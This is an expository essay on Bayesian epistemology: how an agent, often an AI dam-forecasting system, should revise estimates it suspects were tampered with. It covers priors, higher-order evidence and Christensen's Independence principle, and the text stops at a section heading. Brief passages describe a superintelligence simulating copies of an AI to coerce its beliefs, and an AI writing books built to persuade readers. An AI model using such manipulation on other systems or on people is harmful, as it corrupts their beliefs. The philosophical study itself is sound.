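# Whether an AI can rationally disregard its own probability estimates when it believes they were manipulated

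## What it means for an agent's probability estimates to be manipulated

An agent, whether a person or software, sometimes learns that an outsider may have manipulated one of its probability estimates by altering its data, records, starting assumptions or reasoning. Philosophers have mostly studied what the agent should then believe through cases of people who learn that they are drugged, exhausted or short of oxygen. Some AI researchers have instead asked whether a powerful adversary could steer an AI's beliefs. In both settings, the agent has to assess the interference using faculties that the interference may have affected.

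Suppose a forecasting system must estimate whether a dam will hold through a flood. Before seeing any gauge readings, it gives a probability of 0.5 that the dam will hold. It then runs a calculation on the readings that outputs either "holds" or "fails". If nobody interferes, the calculation outputs "holds" with probability 0.95 if the dam will hold and 0.05 if it will not. The output is "holds", so the system raises its estimate to 0.95. It then learns from an access log that an outsider could have altered the inputs, but not whether anyone did. May the system now disregard the 0.95, or must it correct or keep that estimate?

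### Credence, prior and updating

The 0.95 is the system's credence, its degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. One common way to interpret credences is through betting. Under a simplified principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent with credence 0.95 in a claim can acceptably pay up to $95 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true.

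An agent's prior is the set of credences it holds before taking in the evidence at hand. In the dam example, the prior is 0.5 for "holds" and 0.5 for "fails". A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The example has two likelihoods, because a report of "holds" has probability 0.95 if the dam will hold and 0.05 if it will not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls "likelihood" an unfortunate choice of term that statisticians can no longer undo. The term invites confusion because in ordinary English the likelihood of a hypothesis is its probability.

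Updating by Bayes' rule joins these numbers. There are four possibilities, because the dam will hold or fail and the report can be right or wrong in either case. Before the report arrives, the system has a credence of 0.475 in each of the two possibilities with a correct report and 0.025 in each of the two with a mistaken one. The report "holds" is incompatible with two of the four, so their credence drops to zero. The two that remain had 0.475 and 0.025. The system multiplies both by the same factor, here two, so that they again sum to 1:

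P(holds, given the report) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.475 / 0.5 = 0.95

The calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds that the dam will hold are 1 to 1, and the report is 19 times as probable if the dam will hold as it is if the dam will not, so the new odds are 19 to 1. A doctor interpreting a positive diagnostic test does the same calculation, using the test's rates of true and false positives as the likelihoods and the frequency of the disease as the prior.

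In the example, the likelihood and the final credence are both 0.95 only because the prior was even. With a prior of 0.05, the same report would raise the credence only to 0.5, because multiplying prior odds of 1 to 19 by 19 gives even odds. A credence therefore depends on both the prior and the evidence, and someone who wants to change it can do so through either.

### Five places where an outsider can interfere

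An outsider has few ways to manipulate the textbook Bayesian agent, which receives evidence from the world and does everything else without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesianism notes that the usual axioms give such an agent credence 1 in every logical truth, and that the standard updating rule never lowers a credence of 1. The agent therefore cannot represent the possibility that it has botched a proof or lost a memory. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what changes when theorists stop treating the agent as if it stood outside its environment. The agent then has to think of itself as a physical system made "of parts that can be modified". In the dam example, this means someone could tamper with the forecaster itself as well as the gauges.

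The most obvious way to manipulate an agent's probability estimates is to tamper with its evidence. For example, someone could replace the readings from strain gauges before they reach the system, which would then reason correctly from false numbers.

An outsider can also rewrite the system's memory of earlier readings while leaving the incoming ones alone. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Frank Arntzenius, a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by sea, the guardians will replace her memory of the trip with a memory of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and as she walks through the mountains she is certain that she is doing so. When she arrives, her credence that she came by the mountains drops from 1 to 0.5, even though nobody has altered her memory, because she would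 have the same memory if she had come by sea.

The prior is a third target. Suppose an outsider changes the dam system's prior from 0.5 to 0.05. The readings and arithmetic are still correct, but the report "holds" now leads to a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.95. It is hard even to describe this tampering as a fault, because Bayesians disagree about what makes a prior good. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior whose probabilities are consistent with each other, and an outsider can easily install one that meets this standard, so they can object only to where the prior came from. Objective Bayesians also want the prior to be unbiased, which roughly means spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to, so they could object to the 0.05 itself.

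An outsider can also manipulate the calculation itself by editing the code that weighs the readings, so that accurate readings and an untampered prior produce a wrong result. A drug that impairs reasoning does the same to a person.

In the fifth kind of interference, the outsider changes the world and leaves the agent alone. Suppose he wants the system to forecast that the dam will hold, so he sends a crew to reinforce it. The gauges read correctly, the calculation is sound, and the system correctly concludes that the dam will hold. If it discarded the estimate because he had influenced it, it would become less accurate. Yudkowsky describes a stranger version in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016). He supposes that a far more capable AI elsewhere simulates many copies of a given AI. The given AI cannot tell that it is not one of the copies,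 so the more capable AI gains control over what the given AI's most probable surroundings are.

The five categories overlap more than the list suggests. A system's current prior is often a conclusion it reached earlier, so a forged reading from last month can still distort the prior long after the system has deleted the reading. A stored intermediate result is both a memory and a step in the calculation. The most important issue for the agent is which parts it can still use to examine the others. If someone has forged the readings, the system can reason about the forgery with an intact calculation, but if the calculation is corrupted, the system has to rely on that same calculation or on an outside check.

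### Doubting a gauge and doubting one's own reasoning

First-order evidence bears directly on the question, as strain readings and reservoir levels do on whether a dam will hold. Higher-order evidence is about how well the agent has reasoned or can reason. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes a medical resident who settles on a diagnosis and a prescription, then hears from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep bears on the diagnosis only because it is evidence about how well he reasoned. The best-known example is a pilot at an altitude where thin air impairs reasoning without the pilot feeling impaired.

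The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that writers understand the term differently, and that a single piece of evidence can bear on several matters at once. In the dam example, the log casts doubt on the inputs, so it mainly concerns the evidence and gives the system no particular reason to distrust its own inference. If the log showed that the outsider had access to the inference code, it would be higher-order evidence in the full sense.

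Doubt about one's own reasoning goes further than what philosophers call undercutting, in which new information breaks the link between a piece of evidence and a conclusion. Suppose you see a wall that looks red and then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The lamp does not show that the wall is some other colour, but the look of the wall no longer settles the matter. Learning that a gauge is faulty has the same effect on its readings. You can still think that looking red generally supports being red, and that you responded sensibly to what you saw. A forecaster that suspects its own code can rely on neither thought. It has to ask whether the readings ever supported its forecast, and whether it weighed them properly.

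Christensen thinks this contrast, which he takes from Richard Feldman, is close but not quite right, and he illustrates a different one with a murder trial. The evidence against a suspect is overwhelming, and a juror is nearly certain of his guilt. In one version, she learns that the suspect has an identical twin who shares every trait that tied him to the crime. She can reason exactly as before, but the evidence she now has no longer singles out the suspect. In the other version, she learns that someone slipped her a drug that distorts judgements about which explanation is best. The case against the suspect is unchanged, but on Christensen's account she must put aside, at least in part, reasons that may be perfectly good, because she can't trust herself to weigh them.

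He illustrates the same difference with a scientist who will read an experiment's result on Monday. On Sunday she judges that a striking result would not make her confident in her hypothesis if a power surge had thrown the instrument out of calibration. If she learns on Monday that both things happened, she should not be confident then either, so her judgements on the two days agree. In a second version there is no surge, but her coffee on Monday may contain a drug that impairs her assessment of explanations. On Sunday she can see that the result would strongly support the hypothesis whether or not she is drugged, because the drug doesn't affect the instrument or what the result means. But on Monday, when she has the result and may have been drugged, she should not be confident.

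Christensen concedes that this case does not refute Bayesian updating. On Monday the scientist also learns that it is now Monday. The standard theory handles this kind of information badly, and a better theory might close the gap between the two days. But there is no such gap in the case of the surge, even though the surge happens at the same breakfast.

Two further features separate the cases. First, higher-order evidence is usually relative to the agent. If a log shows that someone edited the forecaster's code, the forecaster has reason to doubt its calculations, but an engineer with the same readings and the same log has no reason to doubt her own. A false gauge would mislead both of them. Second, higher-order evidence tends to cast doubt on a conclusion whatever that conclusion is. A sleepless doctor should worry about his diagnosis whichever one he reached, whereas learning that a wall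 is lit by a red lamp undermines the belief that the wall is red but not the belief that it isn't. Deliberate tampering complicates the second point because someone who edits a dam forecast, unlike fatigue, probably pushes it toward a particular answer. An agent that knows which answer the tamperer wanted has more information about its possible error than the doctor has about his.

Not every hint of tampering deserves weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* imagines someone who is told by a smirking, known practical joker that he has swallowed a hallucinogen. It concludes that he may carry on believing as before. The dam system likewise needs to judge whether its log is credible. If it gave up its forecasts whenever a log entry hinted that someone had accessed the system, an outsider could make it abandon a correct forecast of "fails" by planting such an entry,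 without touching the readings or the code.

### What "disregard" can mean

Disregarding an estimate can mean changing the credence, keeping it but not acting on it, or relying instead on an earlier or independent estimate. Confusing these meanings leads to mistakes in arguments about tampering.

The simplest response is to change the credence. The system moves from 0.95 to another number because the log changes how much the report counts as evidence. How far it should move depends on how probable the tampering is and what a tampered calculation would have reported. An agent that does this still uses the estimate but gives it less weight.

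An operator who says "the forecast is still 0.95, but we are evacuating anyway" keeps the credence but declines to act on it. Whether this is really separate from lowering the credence is disputable. Christensen considers a reasoner who may have taken an impairing drug and has just worked out the dose for a critical patient. It would be wrong to write the prescription without getting someone else to confirm it, and Christensen holds that this is because news of the drug should lower the reasoner's confidence. If he is right, the caution already reflects a lower credence. However, wanting a second check is weak evidence that confidence has dropped, because at 0.95 the dam still has a one in twenty chance of failing, which may be reason enough to send an inspector even without the log. But if the log makes the check more worthwhile than it was, and nothing else about the stakes has changed,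 it is hard to see how the operator's confidence could have stayed the same.

Going back means dropping the suspect calculation and returning to an estimate that does not depend on it, such as the prior of 0.5 or the estimate of a second team with its own gauges. The Shangri-La traveller returns to the 0.5 she had before the coin toss. This is more drastic than a discount, since the report then counts for nothing even if tampering was improbable. It also requires an estimate that is itself safe from tampering. Christensen notes that the drugged scientist might recover her confidence if she could perfectly recall, and rightly trust, what she had judged on Sunday. She loses this remedy when he adds that the drug also distorts memories of earlier credences. He stresses that the evidence of possible interference is enough, even if no one ever interfered with her memory or judgement. A forecaster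 is in the same position if the outsider could have altered the stored prior.

The main positions differ over which of these the agent may do. On the simplest, the agent treats tampering as one more hypothesis and updates on the log by Bayes' rule. Defenders of Independence hold that an agent must judge its reliability without relying on the reasoning that is in doubt. Many of them add calibration, which requires the agent's credence to match how often such reasoning can be expected to be right in the circumstances. On the steadfast view, an agent should not change a belief that the first-order evidence supports, even when it has evidence that it is impaired. On the level-splitting view, the agent also keeps the belief, but it believes as well that the evidence probably does not support it. The simulation debate raises the possibility that the agent has made no mistake, because the outsider's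 scenario may be the most probable one by the agent's own prior. Yudkowsky's advice there is that the people who build the AI should keep it out of that contest if they possibly can.

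## How much a calculation is worth once its inputs may have been altered

The simplest proposal is that the dam system should treat its own output like a reading from an instrument that someone may have tampered with. People trust a thermometer only as far as they think it is reliable, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers would treat a person's own beliefs the same way. Roger White explores the difficulties of doing so in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012). Treating beliefs this way seems to imply that a person should not trust her own convictions over someone else's merely because they are hers.

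A forecaster that accepts this works out how likely the output was if the dam will hold and how likely it was if the dam will fail, counting every way the output could have been produced.

### What "holds" is worth when someone may have forced it

Let t be the probability, before the system sees the output, that someone altered the inputs. Assume for now that an outsider is equally likely to tamper whether the dam will hold or fail. The output "holds" can then come from an honest calculation or an altered one. Let a be the probability that an altered calculation outputs "holds" if the dam will hold, and b the probability that it does so if the dam will fail. The likelihoods become:

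P("holds" | dam will hold) = (1 − t) × 0.95 + t × a

P("holds" | dam will fail) = (1 − t) × 0.05 + t × b

The prior was even, so the new credence is the first number divided by the sum of the two. At t = 0.4, the unaltered calculation contributes 0.57 to the first number and 0.03 to the second, and the rest of each depends on what the outsider does.

If the outsider wants people to stay in the valley, he forces "holds" whatever the readings are. Then a and b are both 1, the likelihoods are 0.97 and 0.43, and the credence that the dam will hold is 0.97 / 1.40, or about 0.69. If he wants the system to be wrong, he always forces the false answer, so a is 0 and b is 1, and the credence is 0.57. If he always forces "fails", a report of "holds" is as reliable as it would be without tampering, because he would never have produced it. The table gives the credence, after the output "holds", that the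 dam will hold.

| What the outsider does if he tampers | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.8 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forces "holds" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Forces the false answer | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Makes the output random | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Always forces "fails" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | "holds" cannot occur |

The figure for the first outsider is 0.69. This outsider's calculation always outputs "holds", while an honest one does so only half the time when the prior is even, so seeing "holds" raises the probability of tampering from 0.4 to 0.57. The figure is the average of the honest 0.95, with a weight of 0.43, and the prior of 0.5, with a weight of 0.57. Using the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.77, which is too high because it ignores the evidence of tampering in the output.

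Going back to 0.5 is right only if "holds" was equally probable whether the dam will hold or fail. If the system is certain of tampering, this requires that the tampered result carry no information about the truth, as when the outsider always forces "holds". If tampering is only possible, the output may still have come from the untampered calculation, and ignoring it discards evidence. The output is also informative when the outsider is certain to have forced the false answer, because "holds" then proves that the dam will fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about a person whose beliefs are always false. If this outsider may or may not have tampered, the output is worthless only when t is about 0.47, where the untampered and false outputs cancel out. Above that, "holds" is evidence that the dam will fail.

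The same entry describes a rule from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush that uses a track record instead of a guess about the outsider's aims. Under this rule, if claims that a person believes to degree x have an objective probability y of being true, she should move her credence from x to y. A forecaster whose forecasts of 0.95 come true 70% of the time should say 0.70. The correction can also go upward if the record shows the forecaster is too cautious. But the dam system would need a record made under the same risk of tampering, because forecasts from before the outsider got access would make the system look too reliable.

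### Arguments that would persuade either way

The LessWrong post *On self-deception* describes a harder case, in which the suspect evidence is an argument. A superintelligent AI writes a library of books, each designed to convert one particular reader to a different religion. The reader knows this, picks a book by throwing dice, and becomes a convinced Zoroastrian. When a friend objects that the book was written to convince him whether or not its conclusion is true, he replies that he allowed for this and the evidence was still strong enough. The post describes him as having deceived himself on purpose while remaining mentally consistent.

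A commenter answered that if the reader expected to find incredibly compelling evidence whether or not Zoroastrianism was true, finding it should not change his probability. This is the case in which t is 1 and a equals b. Suppose instead that the AI would convert him with probability 0.99 if the religion is true and 0.90 if it is false. His conversion is 1.1 times as probable if the religion is true as if it is false, which would raise a credence of 0.5 to about 0.52.

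Another commenter illustrated this with a coin that is either fair or lands heads twice as often as tails. A servant tosses it a million times, with orders to report a short run that is 1.58 times as probable if the coin is biased. He reports heads, heads, tails, heads. If he had tossed the coin only four times, this result would favour the biased coin by that factor. But in a million tosses he could almost certainly have found such a run with either coin, so his report is no evidence of bias.

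In an update, the post's author rejected the first commenter's argument. He stipulated that the AI argues validly for anything true, so the book is at least as likely to be valid as the religion is to be true. He concluded that one would have to read the book to say what its reader should believe afterwards. This reply works only if the reader can tell a valid argument from a good fake. Someone who would find a fake just as convincing has only the fact that the book persuaded him. A reader who can check each step of a proof has more evidence than that, which is why a textbook written to convince people of Gödel's theorem can still give them good reason to believe it.

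On the commenters' view, the reader can still learn from the book's contents. He should move toward the conclusion if the arguments are stronger than he expected and away from it if they are weaker. If a brilliant advocate offers only feeble arguments, that suggests no better ones exist.

### What a second calculation adds

Suppose the dam system runs a second calculation on readings from separate gauges, and it also outputs "holds". With no tampering, two independent outputs would bring the system's credence to 0.997. Now suppose that t is again 0.4 and that the outsider always forces "holds" when he tampers. If tampering with one calculation is independent of tampering with the other, each output multiplies the odds by 0.97 / 0.43, or about 2.26. Together they give odds of about 5.1 to 1, or a credence of 0.84.

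If one attacker controls both calculations, they are either both honest or both forced:

P(both "holds" | dam will hold) = 0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 = 0.9415

P(both "holds" | dam will fail) = 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 = 0.4015

The credence is then about 0.70, so the second calculation adds almost nothing to the 0.69 from the first. Rerunning the same code on the same readings checks the readings no better, because the rerun repeats any error they caused.

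More agreement can even lower the credence that the dam will hold. If one attacker controls either all the calculations or none, ten outputs of "holds" leave a credence of about 0.65, and fifty leave 0.53. An unaltered calculation is wrong one time in twenty, so even if the dam will hold, fifty of them would all agree only about 8% of the time, while fifty that the attacker controls would always agree. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect in *Too good to be true*, with examples from archaeological evidence, legal evidence and cryptographers' tests for prime numbers. They find that even low rates of systemic failure make high confidence very hard to reach. Some analyses of the prime-number tests underestimated the rate of false negatives by as much as a factor of 2 to the power of 80.

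E. T. Jaynes describes a related effect in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), with reports of extrasensory perception as his example. A reader who initially thinks deception is more probable than telepathy will treat more spectacular results as stronger evidence of deception.

If nine of the dam system's calculations output "holds" and one outputs "fails", the system can rule out only an attacker who always forces every output. An attacker who knows how the system reasons would leave one output of "fails" in place. No sensible forecaster should therefore accept the odds of about 17 billion to 1 in favour of "holds" that the ten calculations would give if none had been altered. Before trusting either agreement or dissent, the system needs to know which calculations the same person could have altered.

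### Recovering from a tampered prior

Suppose an outsider divides an AI system's odds that the dam will hold by 1,000, so that even odds become 1 to 1,000. If the system finds a trustworthy record of its old prior, it can restore that prior. If it only suspects tampering, it can make a partial correction. Suppose its prior is 0.05 and it assigns a 0.4 probability to someone having lowered it from 0.5. If the tampering is unrelated to whether the dam will hold, the system can start from the weighted average of 0.23. The output "holds" then raises the probability to 0.85, compared with 0.5 for a system that suspects no tampering.

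A system without information about the tampering has to outweigh it with evidence. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds, so ten independent observations in favour of "holds" would multiply them by 1,024 and undo the shift. In practice it would take more, because some observations will favour the wrong answer. If each has a two in three chance of favouring the right one, the system makes a net gain of one doubling for every three observations on average, so it needs about thirty. Three independent outputs of "holds" from the original calculation, each with a ratio of 19, would also be enough.

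No amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, and zero times any number is zero. By contrast, evidence that doubled the odds about a hundred times would bring a prior of one in 10³⁰ near even odds. If an outsider sets the probability that a dam fails to exactly zero, the system could watch live footage of water pouring through the broken dam and conclude only that someone had faked the footage.

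This fault could also be hard to notice from outside. As more footage arrived, the system would conclude that the forgers were thorough and start to expect more pictures of a broken dam and reports of flooded villages. Its predictions of what it would see next could become almost the same as a normal system's. Engineers who checked only those predictions might not notice that the system was still certain the dam was standing.

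### Very small probabilities and ordinary mistakes

A forecast can also be wrong without any attacker. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that this figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability a reader wants is:

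P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

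The correction matters most for extreme estimates. A one in a thousand chance that someone forced the answer "holds" lowers the dam system's 0.95 only to 0.949. Extra uncertainty can in principle move a probability either way, but an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall and one very close to 1 has almost no room to rise, so doubt will nearly always move such estimates toward the middle.

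Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical papers, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, although fields differ and a risk assessment may get more checking than an ordinary paper.

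"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into errors of theory, model and calculation. It counts Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old as an error of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used Imperial units and another expected metric ones.

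Their main examples come from particle physics. An influential analysis put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would produce a dangerous particle at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and a one in ten thousand chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap after the collider had run for five years. The safety case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long, but observers on a planet that had merely been lucky would see the same thing. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, but it showed that experts could miss a serious gap in an argument they were relying on.

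A second argument helps for the same reason as a second calculation, if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Ord and colleagues praise Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using three arguments in sequence. The first relied on black holes decaying, the second would apply if they did not, and the third would apply if the second also failed. But no number of arguments can justify an arbitrarily small probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance that such a figure is wrong is far greater than the figure itself.

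Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside in a footnote, but tampering changes the estimate. An honest mistake in a dam calculation has little to do with whether the dam is weak. An outsider, however, may tamper because he knows the dam is weak and wants to hide it, so the earlier assumption that he is equally likely to tamper whether or not the dam is weak no longer holds. Suppose again that the calculation puts the probability of failure at one in a billion and that the chance of tampering is one in a thousand. If half the dams with altered forecasts fail, the probability of failure is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the figure for an honest mistake.

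### The agent has to estimate t itself

The weak point in all these corrections is the value of t. The access log shows that an outsider could have altered the inputs, but the system has to estimate t (here 0.4) itself, perhaps from how often people with such access have misused it.

Uncertainty about t, the probability of interference, does little harm because only the average value of t matters for a single output. A system that considers t = 0 and t = 0.8 equally likely arrives at the same 0.69 as one that is sure t is 0.4. A bigger difficulty is that the system may be unable to learn anything about t from the outputs alone. If the prior probability that a dam holds is 0.5, an outsider who forces the false answer produces "holds" half the time, as an honest calculation does, so seeing "holds" leaves the probability of interference at 0.4. The system can learn more by comparing past outputs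 with what happened to the dams, if it has records it can trust.

If a system can judge a calculation's output only by how well it fits what the system already believes, it runs a risk, because someone may have altered those beliefs too. Suppose an outsider has lowered the system's prior that a claim holds to 0.05 and left everything else alone. The system still suspects, with probability 0.4, that someone is forcing false answers. When the calculation outputs "holds", the low prior makes that answer look so improbable that the system's suspicion rises to 0.87, even though nobody tampered with the calculation.

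An outsider could also manipulate the system's estimate of t. If he forces the answer "holds" and convinces the system that t is only 0.01, its credence that the dam will hold stays at 0.94. Overestimating the chance of tampering can do as much damage as tampering, because planted evidence of it could reverse a correct forecast of "fails". If that evidence persuaded the system that someone was forcing false answers with probability 0.8, the system would apply the formula correctly and conclude that the dam will hold with probability 0.81.

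Ord and colleagues face a milder version of this problem, since their own argument might be flawed. They reply that even if the chance of a flaw were 90%, the probability of catastrophe in their example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original report's figure. But they acknowledge that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would take a higher-level argument. In science, other people can supply that argument, but a dam system whose code may have been altered would use that same code to estimate t, choose a and b, and apply the formula.

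One commenter on *On self-deception* worried that, in the example of the library of persuasive books, the advice to leave one's probability unchanged assumes the reader will keep following Bayes' rule while a powerful AI tries to make them stop. The commenter thought people are not very good at this. Defenders of Independence say the agent should estimate t without using the reasoning in doubt, but an agent that doubts all its reasoning needs a second estimate of how far to trust the first, then a third of how far to trust the second, and so on.

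## The case for setting suspect reasoning aside

An agent that doubts only one part of its reasoning can use the rest to judge how far to trust that part, so the regress does not immediately arise. Defenders of Independence start from such limited cases, usually that of a pilot who may be short of oxygen.

### The pilot and the logic puzzle

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Aisha is flying a small unpressurized plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps support one answer or the other to degree 0.99, and she has to work out which. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the evidence supports. Then she sees that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She also knows that pilots doing this kind of calculation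 at this altitude reach the correct conclusion only half the time.

If she is as likely to have picked the wrong answer as the right one, the evidence is as likely to support "enough fuel" to degree 0.01 as to degree 0.99. Averaging the two gives:

P(enough fuel) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and it gives her no reason to doubt the gauges. Yet it seems to mean she can no longer rely on anything she had learned from them.

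In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) argues that the pilot should become much less confident even if she suffered no ill effects and did the calculation flawlessly. She can't tell from how she feels that she was unaffected. Elga quotes a pilots' magazine which warns that a hypoxic pilot may feel more confident and relaxed than usual, so her sense that the calculation went well is very weak evidence that it did. He says she should lose confidence because the altitude is evidence that she has reasoned in a way she herself considers bad.

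Christensen makes the same point with a drug that distorts reasoning. Before taking any pills, a volunteer in an experiment gets a practice question that asks which of four options must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He is extremely confident that only "Ferdinand is not a bull" must be true. Then he learns that his coffee contained the drug. About 80% of people are susceptible to it, and they almost always get such puzzles wrong while feeling quite normal.

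The volunteer's answer is right, but Christensen thinks the volunteer should become dramatically less confident in it, even if the volunteer is one of the lucky 20%. He asks anyone who doubts this whether the volunteer could reasonably bet heavily on the answer. But he admits that people disagree. Some he has talked to think the volunteer should obviously be no more than 20% confident, while others feel just as strongly that the volunteer should remain fully confident.

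### The argument that Independence forbids

The volunteer could try to defend his answer as follows:

1. The puzzle's premises guarantee that Ferdinand is not a bull.
2. That is the answer I gave.
3. The drug makes nearly everyone who is susceptible to it give a wrong answer.
4. So I must be immune.

All four statements are true, and the first three strongly support the fourth. But to stay 99% confident of his answer, he would have to be about 99% confident that he is immune. Before he thought about the puzzle, the right figure was 20%, and his only test of his immunity since then has been reasoning that the drug may have affected. Christensen adds that the volunteer has watched videos of earlier subjects who insist that they are immune because they can see that their absurd answers are correct. Since they can make the same argument, he can't use it to tell whether he is in their position.

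The flaw in this argument is surprisingly hard to identify. None of the premises assumes that he is immune, so the argument is not circular in the usual sense. It also does not use a rule of inference that is reliable only if he is immune, since the rules of logic are the same whether or not he took the drug. Christensen concludes that ordinary bans on circular reasoning do not exclude the argument and that something else must rule it out.

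The principle of Independence is meant to stop people from using suspect reasoning to defend itself. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, states it for two people who disagree. When a person assesses someone else's opinion to decide whether to change her own, she should not rely on the reasoning behind her own opinion. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The first should not argue that her friend must have slipped up because the answer is $43. An AI system that judges whether a dam will hold would make the same mistake if someone had edited its code and it inferred from its own output of "holds" that the edit had done no harm.

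Some philosophers think the principle fails when a person has excellent reason to be confident. Suppose the first friend works out the bill on paper, checks it, then repeats the calculation several ways on a calculator and gets $43 each time. Her friend appears to do the same and announces $45. Most people think she can stay confident, yet her only reason for suspecting her friend seems to be her own calculation. Christensen replies that she has another reason. Two people who check that carefully almost never disagree, so something strange has happened. One of them may be joking, lying or having a psychotic episode, and she can rule out more of these possibilities for herself than for her friend. She could have given this argument before she saw the bill, because it does not depend on her answer of $43.

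The dam system may therefore argue that the edit came after its forecast, or that the edited code does not handle readings of this kind, because neither argument depends on what the forecast was. Independence excludes any argument for trusting the forecast that requires assuming the dam will hold.

### Setting aside reasoning without setting aside evidence

The pilot can still take her gauge readings into account when she sets her reasoning aside. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* returns to the restaurant case to explain why. Suppose you know that your friend is particularly bad at calculations with 7s in them, and today's bill contains three 7s. You should then worry less about her disagreement, but you could not take the 7s into account if you had to ignore the figures on the bill. You may therefore use facts about the evidence and about how you reasoned from it, as long as you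 don't assume that the reasoning was sound.

Christensen develops this with a deliberately artificial example. A reliable source tells Alicia two facts about some people's birthdays, and she correctly works out that they entail a third claim. She is 0.99 confident of it. Then she learns that someone had slipped her a drug that distorts this kind of reasoning. When she has taken it before, 30% of her confident conclusions about such problems have been wrong. Christensen thinks her confidence should fall to about 0.7.

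To get this result, Alicia must set aside more than the particular train of thought she went through. The two facts still entail the third, so if she could use that entailment when assessing her reliability, her confidence would go straight back up. Christensen therefore has her set aside the support that the evidence gives to the conclusion. She then asks how likely the conclusion is to be true, given that someone in her condition became highly confident of it from that evidence. He calls the answer, 0.7, her independent hypothetical credence. In effect, she treats herself as a measuring device, much as the dam system treated its calculation when it allowed for forged inputs.

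The evidence still affects the answer, because Alicia would not have become confident of the claim without it. If the drug were weaker, or her evidence of having taken it were weaker, her credence would be closer to 0.99, and if the drug's effect were negligible, her credence would hardly move. Christensen points out that there is no sharp line between such cases and ordinary ones, in which people have no particular reason to doubt themselves. A log entry that makes an edit to the dam system's code only slightly more probable should therefore move the system's forecast only slightly.

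The method also works when only part of the reasoning is in doubt. Christensen imagines a doctor, Freny, who reads a blood test that rules out one disease by a simple step and another by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs statistical thinking but not simple inference. She should remain confident that her patient does not have the first disease but lose her confidence about the second, even though the same test result ruled out both. Similarly, if someone had edited only the part of the dam system that models seepage, the system could still rely on a simple comparison of the water level with the height of the dam.

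Andrew Moon raises a different objection to Independence in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016), and Christensen discusses a version of one of Moon's counterexamples. Boris knows that Cho is reliable. Cho tells him that Peggy is at the party, and that if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where Peggy is. Quinn, whom Boris knows nothing else about, then says that Peggy is not there. Boris seems entitled to dismiss Quinn's claim, even though his reason for doing so depends on the belief that Quinn disputes. Moon would amend Independence to allow for such cases.

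Christensen thinks his own formulation already handles such cases. When a reliable source makes a claim and warns that a particular person will be unreliable about it if it is true, and that person then denies it, the claim is very likely to be true. One can see this without assuming that Peggy is at the party. He admits that Moon's description of Boris's thinking is more natural. That matters little if the question is how confident Boris is entitled to be, but it suggests that people often reach permissible conclusions through reasoning that Independence forbids.

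### How far the credence should move

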